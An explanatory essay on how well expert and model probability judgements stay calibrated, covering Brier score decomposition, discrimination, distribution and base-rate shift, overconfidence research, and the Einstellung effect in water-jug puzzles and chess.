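# Expert Judgement Under Changing Conditions: Can It Stay Calibrated, and What Follows for AI Systems and Their Overseers

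## What does it mean for a judgement to be calibrated, and how can conditions change?

Calibration is the match between the probabilities that a person or tool assigns to events and how often those events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Weather services were among the first to need a check on calibration, since they publish numerical probabilities and learn the outcome within days. Psychologists later ran the same check on students, doctors and other experts, and computer scientists now run it on machine-learning models.

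Experts and automated tools both learn from past cases, so probabilities that matched how often events happened in those cases can stop matching when conditions change. A reader can't tell from a stated 80% alone whether this has happened.

### A table of forecasts

Suppose that Ada forecasts rain on 100 days and only ever uses three numbers.

| Ada's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
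|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but no single day could have shown this, because calibration is a property of a record and takes many forecasts to measure. When she gives an 80% chance of rain, the day should still stay dry one time in five. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) starts from the subjectivist view, on which a probability is a degree of belief and there is no "correct" number in the world to compare a single forecast with.

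A reliability curve plots the same table, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Ada's three points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that events happened less often than the forecaster said, which *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Griffin, 2002) calls overprediction; points above it mean underprediction. A curve flatter than the diagonal means that the forecasts are too extreme at both ends.

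Real forecasts rarely repeat the same few values, so analysts have to group them, and the choice of groups can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew the calibration curve for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups, and got three drastically different curves. To fix this, they use an algorithm that merges neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. They also applied it to a leading European system that runs 52 simulations of the weather. When 9 to 20 of the 52 simulations had rain (17% to 38%), it rained on 12.5% of the days.

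### One score and its three parts

The usual overall mark for probability forecasts goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. Score the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Some authors call this the half-Brier score, because Brier's own version summed over both outcomes and comes out twice as large.)

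Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by announcing what they really believe. If Ada believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and announces $x$, her expected score is $0.7(1-x)^2 + 0.3x^2$, which equals $(x-0.7)^2 + 0.21$ and is smallest only when $x$ is 0.7. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

The same algebra splits the score into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets the steps out for a table like Ada's. Take a group of days on which the forecast was $p$ and rain fell with frequency $q$. The average squared gap in that group is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Now let $w$ be each group's share of the days and $\bar{y}$ the overall frequency of rain. Averaging over the groups gives

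$$\text{Brier} = \sum w(p-q)^2 \; - \; \sum w(q-\bar{y})^2 \; + \; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

The first term is the calibration error, which measures how far the forecasts lie from the observed frequencies. The subtracted term is resolution, which measures how well the forecaster sorted the days into groups whose frequencies differ from the average. The remaining term is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on the weather and is the same for everyone who forecasts those days.

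Two colleagues of Ada's show why it helps to keep the parts separate. Ben knows that it rains on 40% of days and says 40% every morning. Cleo sorts the days exactly as Ada does but exaggerates, saying 0% where Ada says 10% and 100% where Ada says 80%. (The last two rows of the table are measures explained below.)

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Resolution | 0.084 | 0 | 0.084 |
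| Outcome uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.240 | 0.172 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Ben is as well calibrated as Ada, but his forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that always giving the average rate is the only way to be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination. Cleo is miscalibrated but still outperforms Ben by a clear margin. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the rule of thumb that a forecast is useful when its resolution exceeds its calibration error, and Cleo's resolution is five times her calibration error.

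The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, proposes calibration as the main standard for everyday judgement. Its guide compares calibration to good form in weightlifting and resolution to the weight on the bar, because anyone can learn good form but few people can lift heavy weights. That seems sensible as advice on what to train, but using calibration to choose whom to listen to would rank Ben and Ada equally.

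*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of rain before every wet day and a 100% chance before every dry one has the highest possible resolution, because the forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, but also the worst possible Brier score, 1.

### Discrimination, intercept, slope

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that, in a random pair of one rainy day and one dry day, the rainy day had the higher forecast, counting a tie as half. Ada's record has 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The rainy day has the higher forecast in 1,728 of them and ties in 504, so her AUROC is (1,728 + 252)/2,400, or about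 0.83. Ben's pairs are all ties, so his AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from chance.

That calculation uses only the order of the forecasts, so Cleo's exaggeration doesn't lower her score. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

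ADNEX also shows what the calibration intercept and slope are for. Its developers built it on data from patients seen between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women seen between 2015 and 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Discrimination was high (AUROC 0.91), but 23% more tumours were malignant than the model's probabilities implied.

Both measures use log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The calibration intercept is the constant you would add to every log-odds forecast to make the forecasts correct on average. Zero is ideal, while a positive value means the forecasts are too low and a negative value means they are too high. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which is equivalent to multiplying all odds by about 2.2, so a stated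 10% should have been nearer 20%. Doctors often recommend the more extensive operation at a threshold of 10%, so an error of that size could change treatment.

The calibration slope measures whether forecasts are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, for instance, events forecast at 90% happen 75% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen 25% of the time. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is about right, but its forecasts were still too low. A good slope alone therefore doesn't show that forecasts are well calibrated. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, reviewed 33 papers that tested medical prediction models and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

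Machine-learning papers usually report expected calibration error. To calculate it, we sort the forecasts into groups, find the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and average these differences, weighting each by the size of its group. Cleo's expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.10, so her forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by ten percentage points on average.

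The calibration error is easy to read but rather fragile. Too-high and too-low forecasts within one group can cancel out, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, which makes the error look smaller. Chance variation makes it look larger, and *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the usual estimate is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. The result also depends on the number of groups. When *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed the error for the language model GPT-5.2 on a standard knowledge test, moving from 10 groups to 20 changed the result by up to about 13% of its value, because the model's confidence was almost always one of a few round numbers such as 95 and 100. Ben scores a perfect zero on this measure, so a calibration figure reported without a measure of discrimination deserves some suspicion.

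### Three things people mean by overconfidence

In everyday speech, we would call Cleo overconfident. Researchers use the word for at least three different things, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes with examples from a ten-question quiz.

A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his score. A student who thinks hers was the best score in the class, when half the class did better, has ranked herself too high, which Moore and Healy call overplacement. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is right, whatever the answer is. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, they are overprecise, even though they expected to do badly.

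Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence most closely related to calibration. In the standard test, people answer a numerical question, such as how long the Nile is, with a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. These ranges should miss the truth one time in ten, but in the studies that Moore and Healy cite, they missed it more than half the time.

The three need to be kept apart because they do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks people overestimate their own score but rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. Suppose a woman expects to get about five out of ten on a quiz, but it is very hard and everybody scores two. She has a rough sense of how it went, so her estimate of her own score falls between her expectation and the truth, at perhaps three. She knows even less about how the others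 did, so her estimate for them stays closer to five, at perhaps four. She has overestimated her score and also believes she did worse than average. A perfectly rational person with imperfect information would make both errors, so overestimation on a hard task is weak evidence of bias. Overprecision is more persistent. Changing how the question is put affects how much of it people show, but does not turn it into underprecision.

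Much of the older evidence does not distinguish overestimation from overprecision. In the most popular design, people choose between two answers and state how sure they are that they chose correctly. Too much certainty is then both at once, and no analysis of the data can separate them. According to the review *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), economists use "overconfidence" in another way, sometimes inferring it from unwise behaviour and inaccurate predictions.

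### How conditions can change

All these measures pool a forecaster's record, which can hide a change. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 30% in a hundred cases. The event happens 5 times in the first fifty cases and, after something changes, 25 times in the last fifty. The total is 30 out of 100, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated despite being badly wrong in both periods. The formal definition used in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) can also hide such a change, because it groups together all the rounds on which the forecaster gave the same number, however far apart in time.

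Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. $X$ stands for the signs a forecaster sees, such as symptoms or pixels, and $Y$ for the outcome. The kind of shift depends on which part of the relationship between $X$ and $Y$ stays the same.

The mix of cases may change while the outcome for any given case stays as likely as before, so $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The shift does harm only if a forecaster has $P(Y \mid X)$ wrong for some possible cases, but most forecasters do, and their errors tend to be in the kinds of cases that were rare in the past.

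The base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the population, may change. $P(Y)$ then changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but produces the same symptoms in those who have it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) adds that developers often create this shift themselves by including extra examples of a rare condition in the training data.

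The relation between signs and outcomes may instead change, so that $P(Y \mid X)$ moves even if the cases look the same. Careful spelling was once decent evidence that an email from a bank was genuine, but it no longer is once fraudsters spell well too. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes this kind of change, known as concept drift, as perhaps the hardest to adapt to, since that relation is what a model is trained to learn.

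These kinds of change overlap more than the formulas imply. When a disease becomes rarer, its symptoms become rarer too, so the mix of cases changes with the base rate. A patient with a given set of symptoms is also less likely to be ill than before. Under a pure base-rate shift, the signs "keep their meaning" in the sense that each remains as common among the sick, and as common among the healthy, as it was before. In practice, several things can change at once, and hospital prediction tools often lose calibration gradually as they do.

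### A base-rate shift, worked through

If only the base rate changes, the correction is exact. For example, a tool may be calibrated in a population where 10% of people have a disease, and the rate may then fall to 5%.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people under the old rate, 1,000 are sick and 9,000 are healthy. The tool gives a forecast of 50% to 180 of the sick (18%) and 180 of the healthy (2%). Half of the people given that forecast are sick, so it is calibrated. Under the new rate, 500 of the 10,000 are sick and 9,500 are healthy. Sick and healthy people each show the same signs as often as before, so the same 18% and 2% get the 50% forecast, which is now 90 sick people and 190 healthy ones. The tool still gives each of them a 50% chance of being sick, but the correct figure is 90/280, or about 32%.

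Bayes' rule gives the same answer without any counting. Multiply the odds of each forecast by the new base-rate odds over the old:

$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.474$$

A forecast of 50% has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.474 gives 0.474, which corresponds to a probability of 0.474/1.474, or 32%. The multiplier is the same for every case, but the change in percentage points depends on the original forecast.

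| Tool's forecast | Correct forecast at the new base rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 81% |

In log-odds, the uncorrected tool now has a calibration intercept of about −0.75 and a slope of exactly 1. This error causes harm at decision thresholds. If doctors treat anyone at 50% or above, they now treat everyone the tool places between 50% and 68%, patients they would leave untreated if the tool's probabilities were correct.

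The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same positive number, so it leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The shift didn't change the AUROC either, because AUROC compares the forecasts for a random sick person and a random healthy one, and the forecasts within each group are distributed as before. Anyone who checked the tool by its AUROC alone would see nothing wrong.

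Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, tested this correction on models that predict antibiotic resistance, using records from four US medical centres. They trained the models on three centres, applied them to the fourth, and then adjusted for the fourth centre's resistance rate. In the five comparisons where that rate differed from the training data by at least three percentage points, the adjustment reduced expected calibration error in four, and the average fell from 0.061 to 0.037. When they resampled the data to mimic a place with 40% resistance, the median error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. These results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers used the test data's actual resistance rate, which a hospital would have to estimate from older records.

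*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction also carries over any error in the original log-odds at full size. The multiplier is right only while the signs remain equally strong evidence of the disease. Suppose that in the example above a harmless infection starts to produce the same symptoms, so that 6% of healthy people land in the 50% group instead of 2%. The group then holds 90 sick people and 570 healthy ones, so the true figure is 14%. Someone who knew the new base rate and did the arithmetic correctly would still say 32%, and would discover the error only by following up the people in that group.

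## How well calibrated are experts when conditions are stable?

Weather forecasters are very well calibrated, but most experts psychologists have tested are overconfident even when their field is stable. Experts usually make better estimates than novices, but their advantage is much less reliable when they judge how far off those estimates might be.

### Better estimates, narrower ranges

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts with novices by giving the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, people gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer, and the researchers told them to expect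 about four of the 40 ranges to miss it.

When the answer was a percentage, such as the share of students who were graduates, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts knew more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth. But their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

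A range contains the true value only if its midpoint is off by no more than half the range's width. Suppose the true figure is 30%. A novice estimates 34% to 66%, so the midpoint is 20 points too high and half the width is 16 points. An expert estimates 32% to 48%, so the midpoint is 10 points too high and half the width is 8 points. The expert's error and width are both half the novice's, yet both ranges miss the true figure. If the expert had used the novice's width with the same midpoint, the range would have been 24% to 56%, which contains the true figure.

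A narrow range can be useful even when it misses the true value. If a house sells for $525,000, most bidders would rather have had an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which misses the price, than one of $200,000 to $800,000, which contains it. But narrow ranges can mislead a listener who takes the "90%" literally. In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to 136 other students and asked how often the earlier groups' ranges had contained the true value. The students guessed 48% for novices, which was fairly close, and 75% for experts, which was far too high.

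When the answer was a quantity, 43% of the experts' ranges contained the true value, compared with 36% of the novices' ranges. The researchers suspect that the novices could not make their ranges wide enough for the IT quantities, which averaged over 27 billion.

These results might understate what working experts can do, because the participants knew a lot about a university but didn't estimate figures about it for a living. However, most of the studies of professionals that McKenzie and colleagues review have similar results.

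| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Students and IT professionals, on their own subject | 90% | 43–44% |
| The same people, on the other subject | 90% | 36–41% |
| Professionals in advertising, petroleum, money management and other fields | 90–95% | typically 40–60% |
| Experts and novices forecasting exchange rates a day or a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
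| Auditors judging account balances | 98% | 93% |

The auditors are the exception, and their 50% and 80% ranges were too wide. But the experimenters had first trained them in detail on probability and let them revise their answers, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from their auditing work.

### Surer when right and when wrong

A range tests whether experts know how far off they might be. Researchers can also test whether experts know which of their answers are wrong. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts' and nonexperts' confidence in their choices in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall, and more confident than nonexperts when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts, and sometimes more. Their resolution, meaning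 how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was about as low as the nonexperts'.

Experts can be less overconfident overall and yet more confident when they are wrong. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

| | Correct answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 85% | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
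| Novice | 55% | 70% | 68% | 69% | 14 points |

The expert looks better calibrated because she makes fewer mistakes, although she is surer of each one, so her calibration depends on her continuing to be right. If conditions change and only 60% of her answers are right, while her confidence in right and wrong answers stays the same, her average confidence barely falls, to 83%. She is then overconfident by 23 points, which is worse than the novice.

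Whether experts seem overconfident also depends on who counts as an expert. The review *Are experts overconfident?* sorts studies by whether they define experts by time on the job, knowledge test scores, or job title or degree. Experts were overprecise under every definition, although according to the review nearly everyone is. People with long experience or an impressive title typically overestimated how often they were right, while results for people with high test scores were mixed. The few studies of overplacement found that experts tend to rank themselves too low.

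Professional titles seem a particularly weak basis for trust. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, reserve the word "expertise" for knowledge that repeatedly leads to superior performance, because an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently without making accurate predictions.

### What the well-calibrated experts have in common

The official rain forecasts of the US National Weather Service have long been human judgements. A 1985 evaluation by Allan Murphy and Barbara Brown found that human forecasts of some kinds of weather were more accurate than the statistical methods then available. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe the forecasters' calibration as the most striking success in the literature. They also list good results for experts on horse racing and interest rates, and for the tournament bridge players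 in Gideon Keren's 1987 study. Keren asked players for the probability that a contract (the number of tricks one side has promised to win) would be made. The experts' probabilities matched the results closely, while amateurs were overconfident.

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. People must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many burning buildings. A share price gives no such warning, since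 traders would already have acted on it.

A regular environment can still contain plenty of chance. In bridge, for example, good players lose some hands, but better bids win more often in the long run and players learn the result within minutes.

The psychologist James Shanteau had drawn up lists in 1992 that fit this account fairly well. Experienced livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Shanteau also noted that experts do better when the thing they judge is stable than when it changes.

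Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists, because one profession can include tasks of both kinds. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and bad at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. It is also a source of overconfidence, because a financial analyst who gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements may be just as confident about long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

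Feedback can also mislead. Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, uses the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people. Weather forecasters can't make this mistake, because their actions don't affect whether it rains.

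This account can become circular. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term politics is unpredictable largely from experts' failure to predict it, but some participants in later geopolitical forecasting tournaments were well calibrated. It is safer to examine the cues and the feedback before looking at the experts' results.

Calibration also seems to need something more than the two requirements for skill. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week in a game with fixed odds, but Wright and colleagues report a study in which dealers judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people. The usual explanation is that dealers don't bet on their own judgement, so they have no reason to pay attention. Weather forecasters, by contrast, practise putting numbers on their uncertainty every day, and the public complains when they are wrong. Wright and colleagues use the term "learnability"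 for how far a task lets people learn to give valid probabilities, and recommend checking it before asking an expert for a probability.

### Judging the case and neglecting the base rate

Poor feedback explains why experts fail to improve, but not which way they will err. In their 2002 review of experts on the job, Koehler and colleagues tried to explain the direction of the errors. They proposed that experts form an impression of how strong the evidence is in the case at hand and turn that impression into a probability. Experts then give too little weight to facts about the whole class of cases, such as the base rate and how well this kind of evidence predicts outcomes.

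In 1982, the physician David Eddy found that doctors writing about breast X-rays confused the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray. Suppose 1% of the women examined have cancer, and the X-ray is positive for 80% of those women and 10% of the rest. A doctor who confuses the two probabilities tells a woman with a positive result that she has an 80% chance of cancer, when the correct figure is about 7%.

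Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, set out the formal version of the account. Environments vary in their base rate and in how well the available signs predict the outcome. Judges vary in their general lean towards or away from the outcome and in how extreme their stated probabilities are. For any environment, exactly one combination of lean and extremeness gives perfect calibration. Judges who don't adjust the two will therefore be calibrated only in environments they happen to fit. Elsewhere, their probabilities will be too high where the outcome is rare, too low where it is common, too extreme where the signs are weak, and not extreme enough where the signs are strong.

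The odds multiplier from the previous section shows how large the errors can get. For example, an expert might be perfectly calibrated when half of all cases have the outcome but ignore the base rate completely.

| Expert says | Correct if the base rate is 10% | Correct if it is 50% | Correct if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 31% | 80% | 97% |

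The expert is the same in every column. If the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, she still says 80% about the same kind of case and ranks cases just as well. Her excellent calibration in the middle column is therefore poor evidence that she would be well calibrated in either of the others.

People give base rates some weight when they judge individual cases. Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2012), in *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments*, studied this with a simulated stock market. Participants saw four figures for a company (its sales and costs at home and abroad) and learned whether its share price rose. After many rounds, they judged new companies. In an earlier experiment of this kind, participants learned the base rate of price rises accurately and could report it when asked. But they used it only partly when judging a single company, although they were paid for good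 calibration, and they didn't adjust for how well the four figures predicted prices. So telling experts the base rate may not be enough, since they may already know it.

### A field test with inventors

Åstebro and Koehler tested the account on a Canadian programme that advises inventors whether to continue with an idea. An analyst spent five to seven hours on each idea, rated it on 37 points such as expected profitability and development risk, and then gave it an overall grade from A (recommended for development) to E (stop). The researchers telephoned inventors to find out which ideas had earned any sales. Of 559 ideas graded between 1989 and 1993, 60 had earned sales, a base rate of 11%.

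| Grade | Ideas | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% |
| B | 38 | 24% |
| C | 82 | 20% |
| D | 341 | 4% |
| E | 70 | 1% |

The analysts ranked ideas well, with an AUROC of 0.81. As the case-based account predicts for a rare outcome that is hard to foresee, the probabilities implied by their grades were both too high and too extreme. Fitting the formal model showed that the analysts leaned slightly against success, but by only about a seventh of what good calibration required. They leaned much further against the 201 ideas with the most uncertain prospects, of which about 4% reached the market, but again not far enough. (The paper prints that base rate as 0.37, which can't be right if only 60 ideas succeeded in total.)

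The ranking result is solid, but the evidence of overprediction is weaker than it first appears, because the analysts never stated any probabilities. The researchers counted grades A to C as predictions of success, built a statistical model of which ideas would get those grades, and treated the model's output as the analysts' probability of success. The analysts gave 148 ideas, or 26% of the total, a C or better, so these probabilities had to average well above 11%. But a C only meant that the idea was worth a limited effort, and an analyst might sensibly give that grade to an idea with a one-in-five chance. Before seeing any of these data, the senior analyst said that the programme expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed. The analysts may have known the base rate and neglected it, like the participants in the stock market experiment, or they may never have meant their grades as forecasts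 of that kind.

The study also can't show what happens when a base rate moves, because this one hardly did. Among 465 ideas graded between 1994 and 2001, 9% reached the market. The analysts had become far more pessimistic, however, and gave 83% of these later ideas a D. Åstebro and Koehler report that the analysts stayed accurate, classifying 81% of the later ideas correctly, up from 79%, but giving mostly Ds is an easy way to be right when most ideas fail. Of the 40 later ideas that succeeded, only 14 had received a C or better, compared with 45 of the 60 earlier successes. The AUROC calculated from the later grades is about 0.60, not far above chance. The analysts had almost no systematic feedback (they clipped newspaper articles about past clients), and they would not have noticed the decline from their percentage of correct answers.

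### Could the overconfidence be an artefact?

Some psychologists think researchers create part of the overconfidence they measure. Gerd Gigerenzer and others argued in the 1990s that people's confidence matches their accuracy on the questions they normally meet, but that quiz writers prefer questions with surprising answers. For example, someone asked which of two cities is larger may pick the capital and be right for 80% of all the pairs she could be asked about. If she is 80% confident in each answer, she will still look badly overconfident on a quiz full of pairs like Canberra and Sydney, where the capital is the smaller city.

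Random error can have a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster faces 100 events that each have an 80% chance of happening. Her estimates are right on average, but they vary at random, so she says 70% for half of the events and 90% for the other half. The events she put at 90% happen 80% of the time, so she looks overconfident about those and underconfident about the ones she put at 70%. Wright and colleagues accept that random error explains much, but not all, of the miscalibration researchers have measured.

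Both points are good reasons to be wary of small gaps between confidence and accuracy, but they don't explain the larger findings. Wavering makes forecasts too extreme in both directions but leaves the forecaster's average at 80%, so it can't produce probabilities that are consistently too high when an outcome is rare and too low when it is common. It would also have to be very large to explain the ranges. If errors follow a bell curve, then for a 90% range to contain the truth only 44% of the time, the random error in where people place it would have to be more than two and a half times the uncertainty they think they have. Anyone whose estimates vary that much should be giving wider ranges.

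McKenzie and colleagues wrote their own questions, so their overall hit rates may be somewhat too low if they favoured questions with surprising answers. But experts and novices answered the same questions, which makes it harder to attribute their similar hit rates to the choice of questions. Nobody picks tomorrow's exchange rate for being surprising, yet the experts' 90% ranges for exchange rates still missed about half the time.

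## Why do experts keep using a solution that is no longer the best?

Much of an expert's skill is recognising a familiar kind of problem and recalling what worked before. This saves time while the old solution is still the best one, but a familiar solution can also stop an expert from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set, and researchers have also looked for it in language models. People affected by it usually don't know they have missed a better solution, so they have no reason to become less confident.

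### Luchins's water jugs

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles about jugs of water. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* works through two of them. In one, the task is to measure out exactly 100 units using jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. You fill the 127-unit jug, pour from it to fill the 21-unit jug, which leaves 106, and then fill the 3-unit jug from it twice, which leaves 100. Luchins gave his volunteers several more puzzles that could be solved the same way, and they soon became quick at it.

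Luchins then gave the volunteers jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The routine still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) write in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80% of the volunteers missed the short method. Luchins next gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve. (An example would be jugs of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25, where the routine gives 42 but 28 − 3 gives 25.) Among people who had practised the routine, 64% failed this puzzle, compared with 5% of a control group that had not practised it.

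Luchins believed that practice beyond the first puzzle made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice puzzles.

| Practice puzzles | Used the short method on both puzzles where either worked | Solved the puzzle that needed the short method |
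|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups had only about 13 students each, so the individual percentages are rough. Even so, the effect on the final puzzle was much weaker than in Luchins's experiment. Luchins's volunteers had done five practice puzzles, and in this study everyone with that much practice solved the final one. Most students failed only after 40 practice puzzles. Students with more practice were also faster at the routine. Those who did 40 practice puzzles took about 18 seconds on the last one, while those who did only one took 32 seconds.

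How people work on a problem also affects how much they stick to an old routine. *Einstellung defused* found that participants who handled real jars at a sink stuck to the routine less than those who worked on paper.

### The same effect in chess masters

Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues adapted Luchins's design to tournament chess, where ratings measure skill unusually well. The average rating is 1500, with a standard deviation of 200, and every player they counted as an expert was at least three standard deviations above average.

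The players had to find the shortest way to win from a position that contained two forced checkmates. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every keen young player learns, in which a queen sacrifice traps the enemy king behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw a second position, identical except that one black bishop stood on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. The researchers also gave the second position to weaker players, to measure how hard the shorter mate was to find when there was no familiar alternative.

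| Rank (standard deviations above average) | Found the short mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not | Success with both available, as predicted by other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (5.5) | 100% | not tested | not asked |
| International master (5) | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Master (4) | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate master (3) | 0% | 100% | 59% |
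| Class A (2) | not tested | 63% | not asked |
| Class B (1) | not tested | 13% | not asked |
| Class C (0) | not tested | 0% | not asked |

Every expert who missed the short mate could find it once the familiar mate was gone, so they did not lack the knowledge. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues compared experts facing both mates with weaker players facing only the short one. International masters did about as well as Class A players, and masters about as well as Class B players. In both cases, the familiar mate lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% of the available game points.

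Candidate masters and Class C players scored the same, but this is weak evidence for that figure because both scored zero, the lowest possible score. A second experiment avoided this problem. It asked players for the best move in five more ordinary positions, one of them much easier than the rest. In the four harder positions, when the familiar move was available, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. When the familiar move was unavailable, players three standard deviations below each of these groups found the best move 91%, 66% and 47% of the time, respectively.

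The players thought aloud as they worked. In the first experiment, all of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who found the short mate typically did so within 7 to 10 seconds, while those who failed searched for 8 or 9 seconds before declaring the smothered mate the answer, although they had unlimited time. So the stronger players did not succeed by searching longer.

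### What other experts expected

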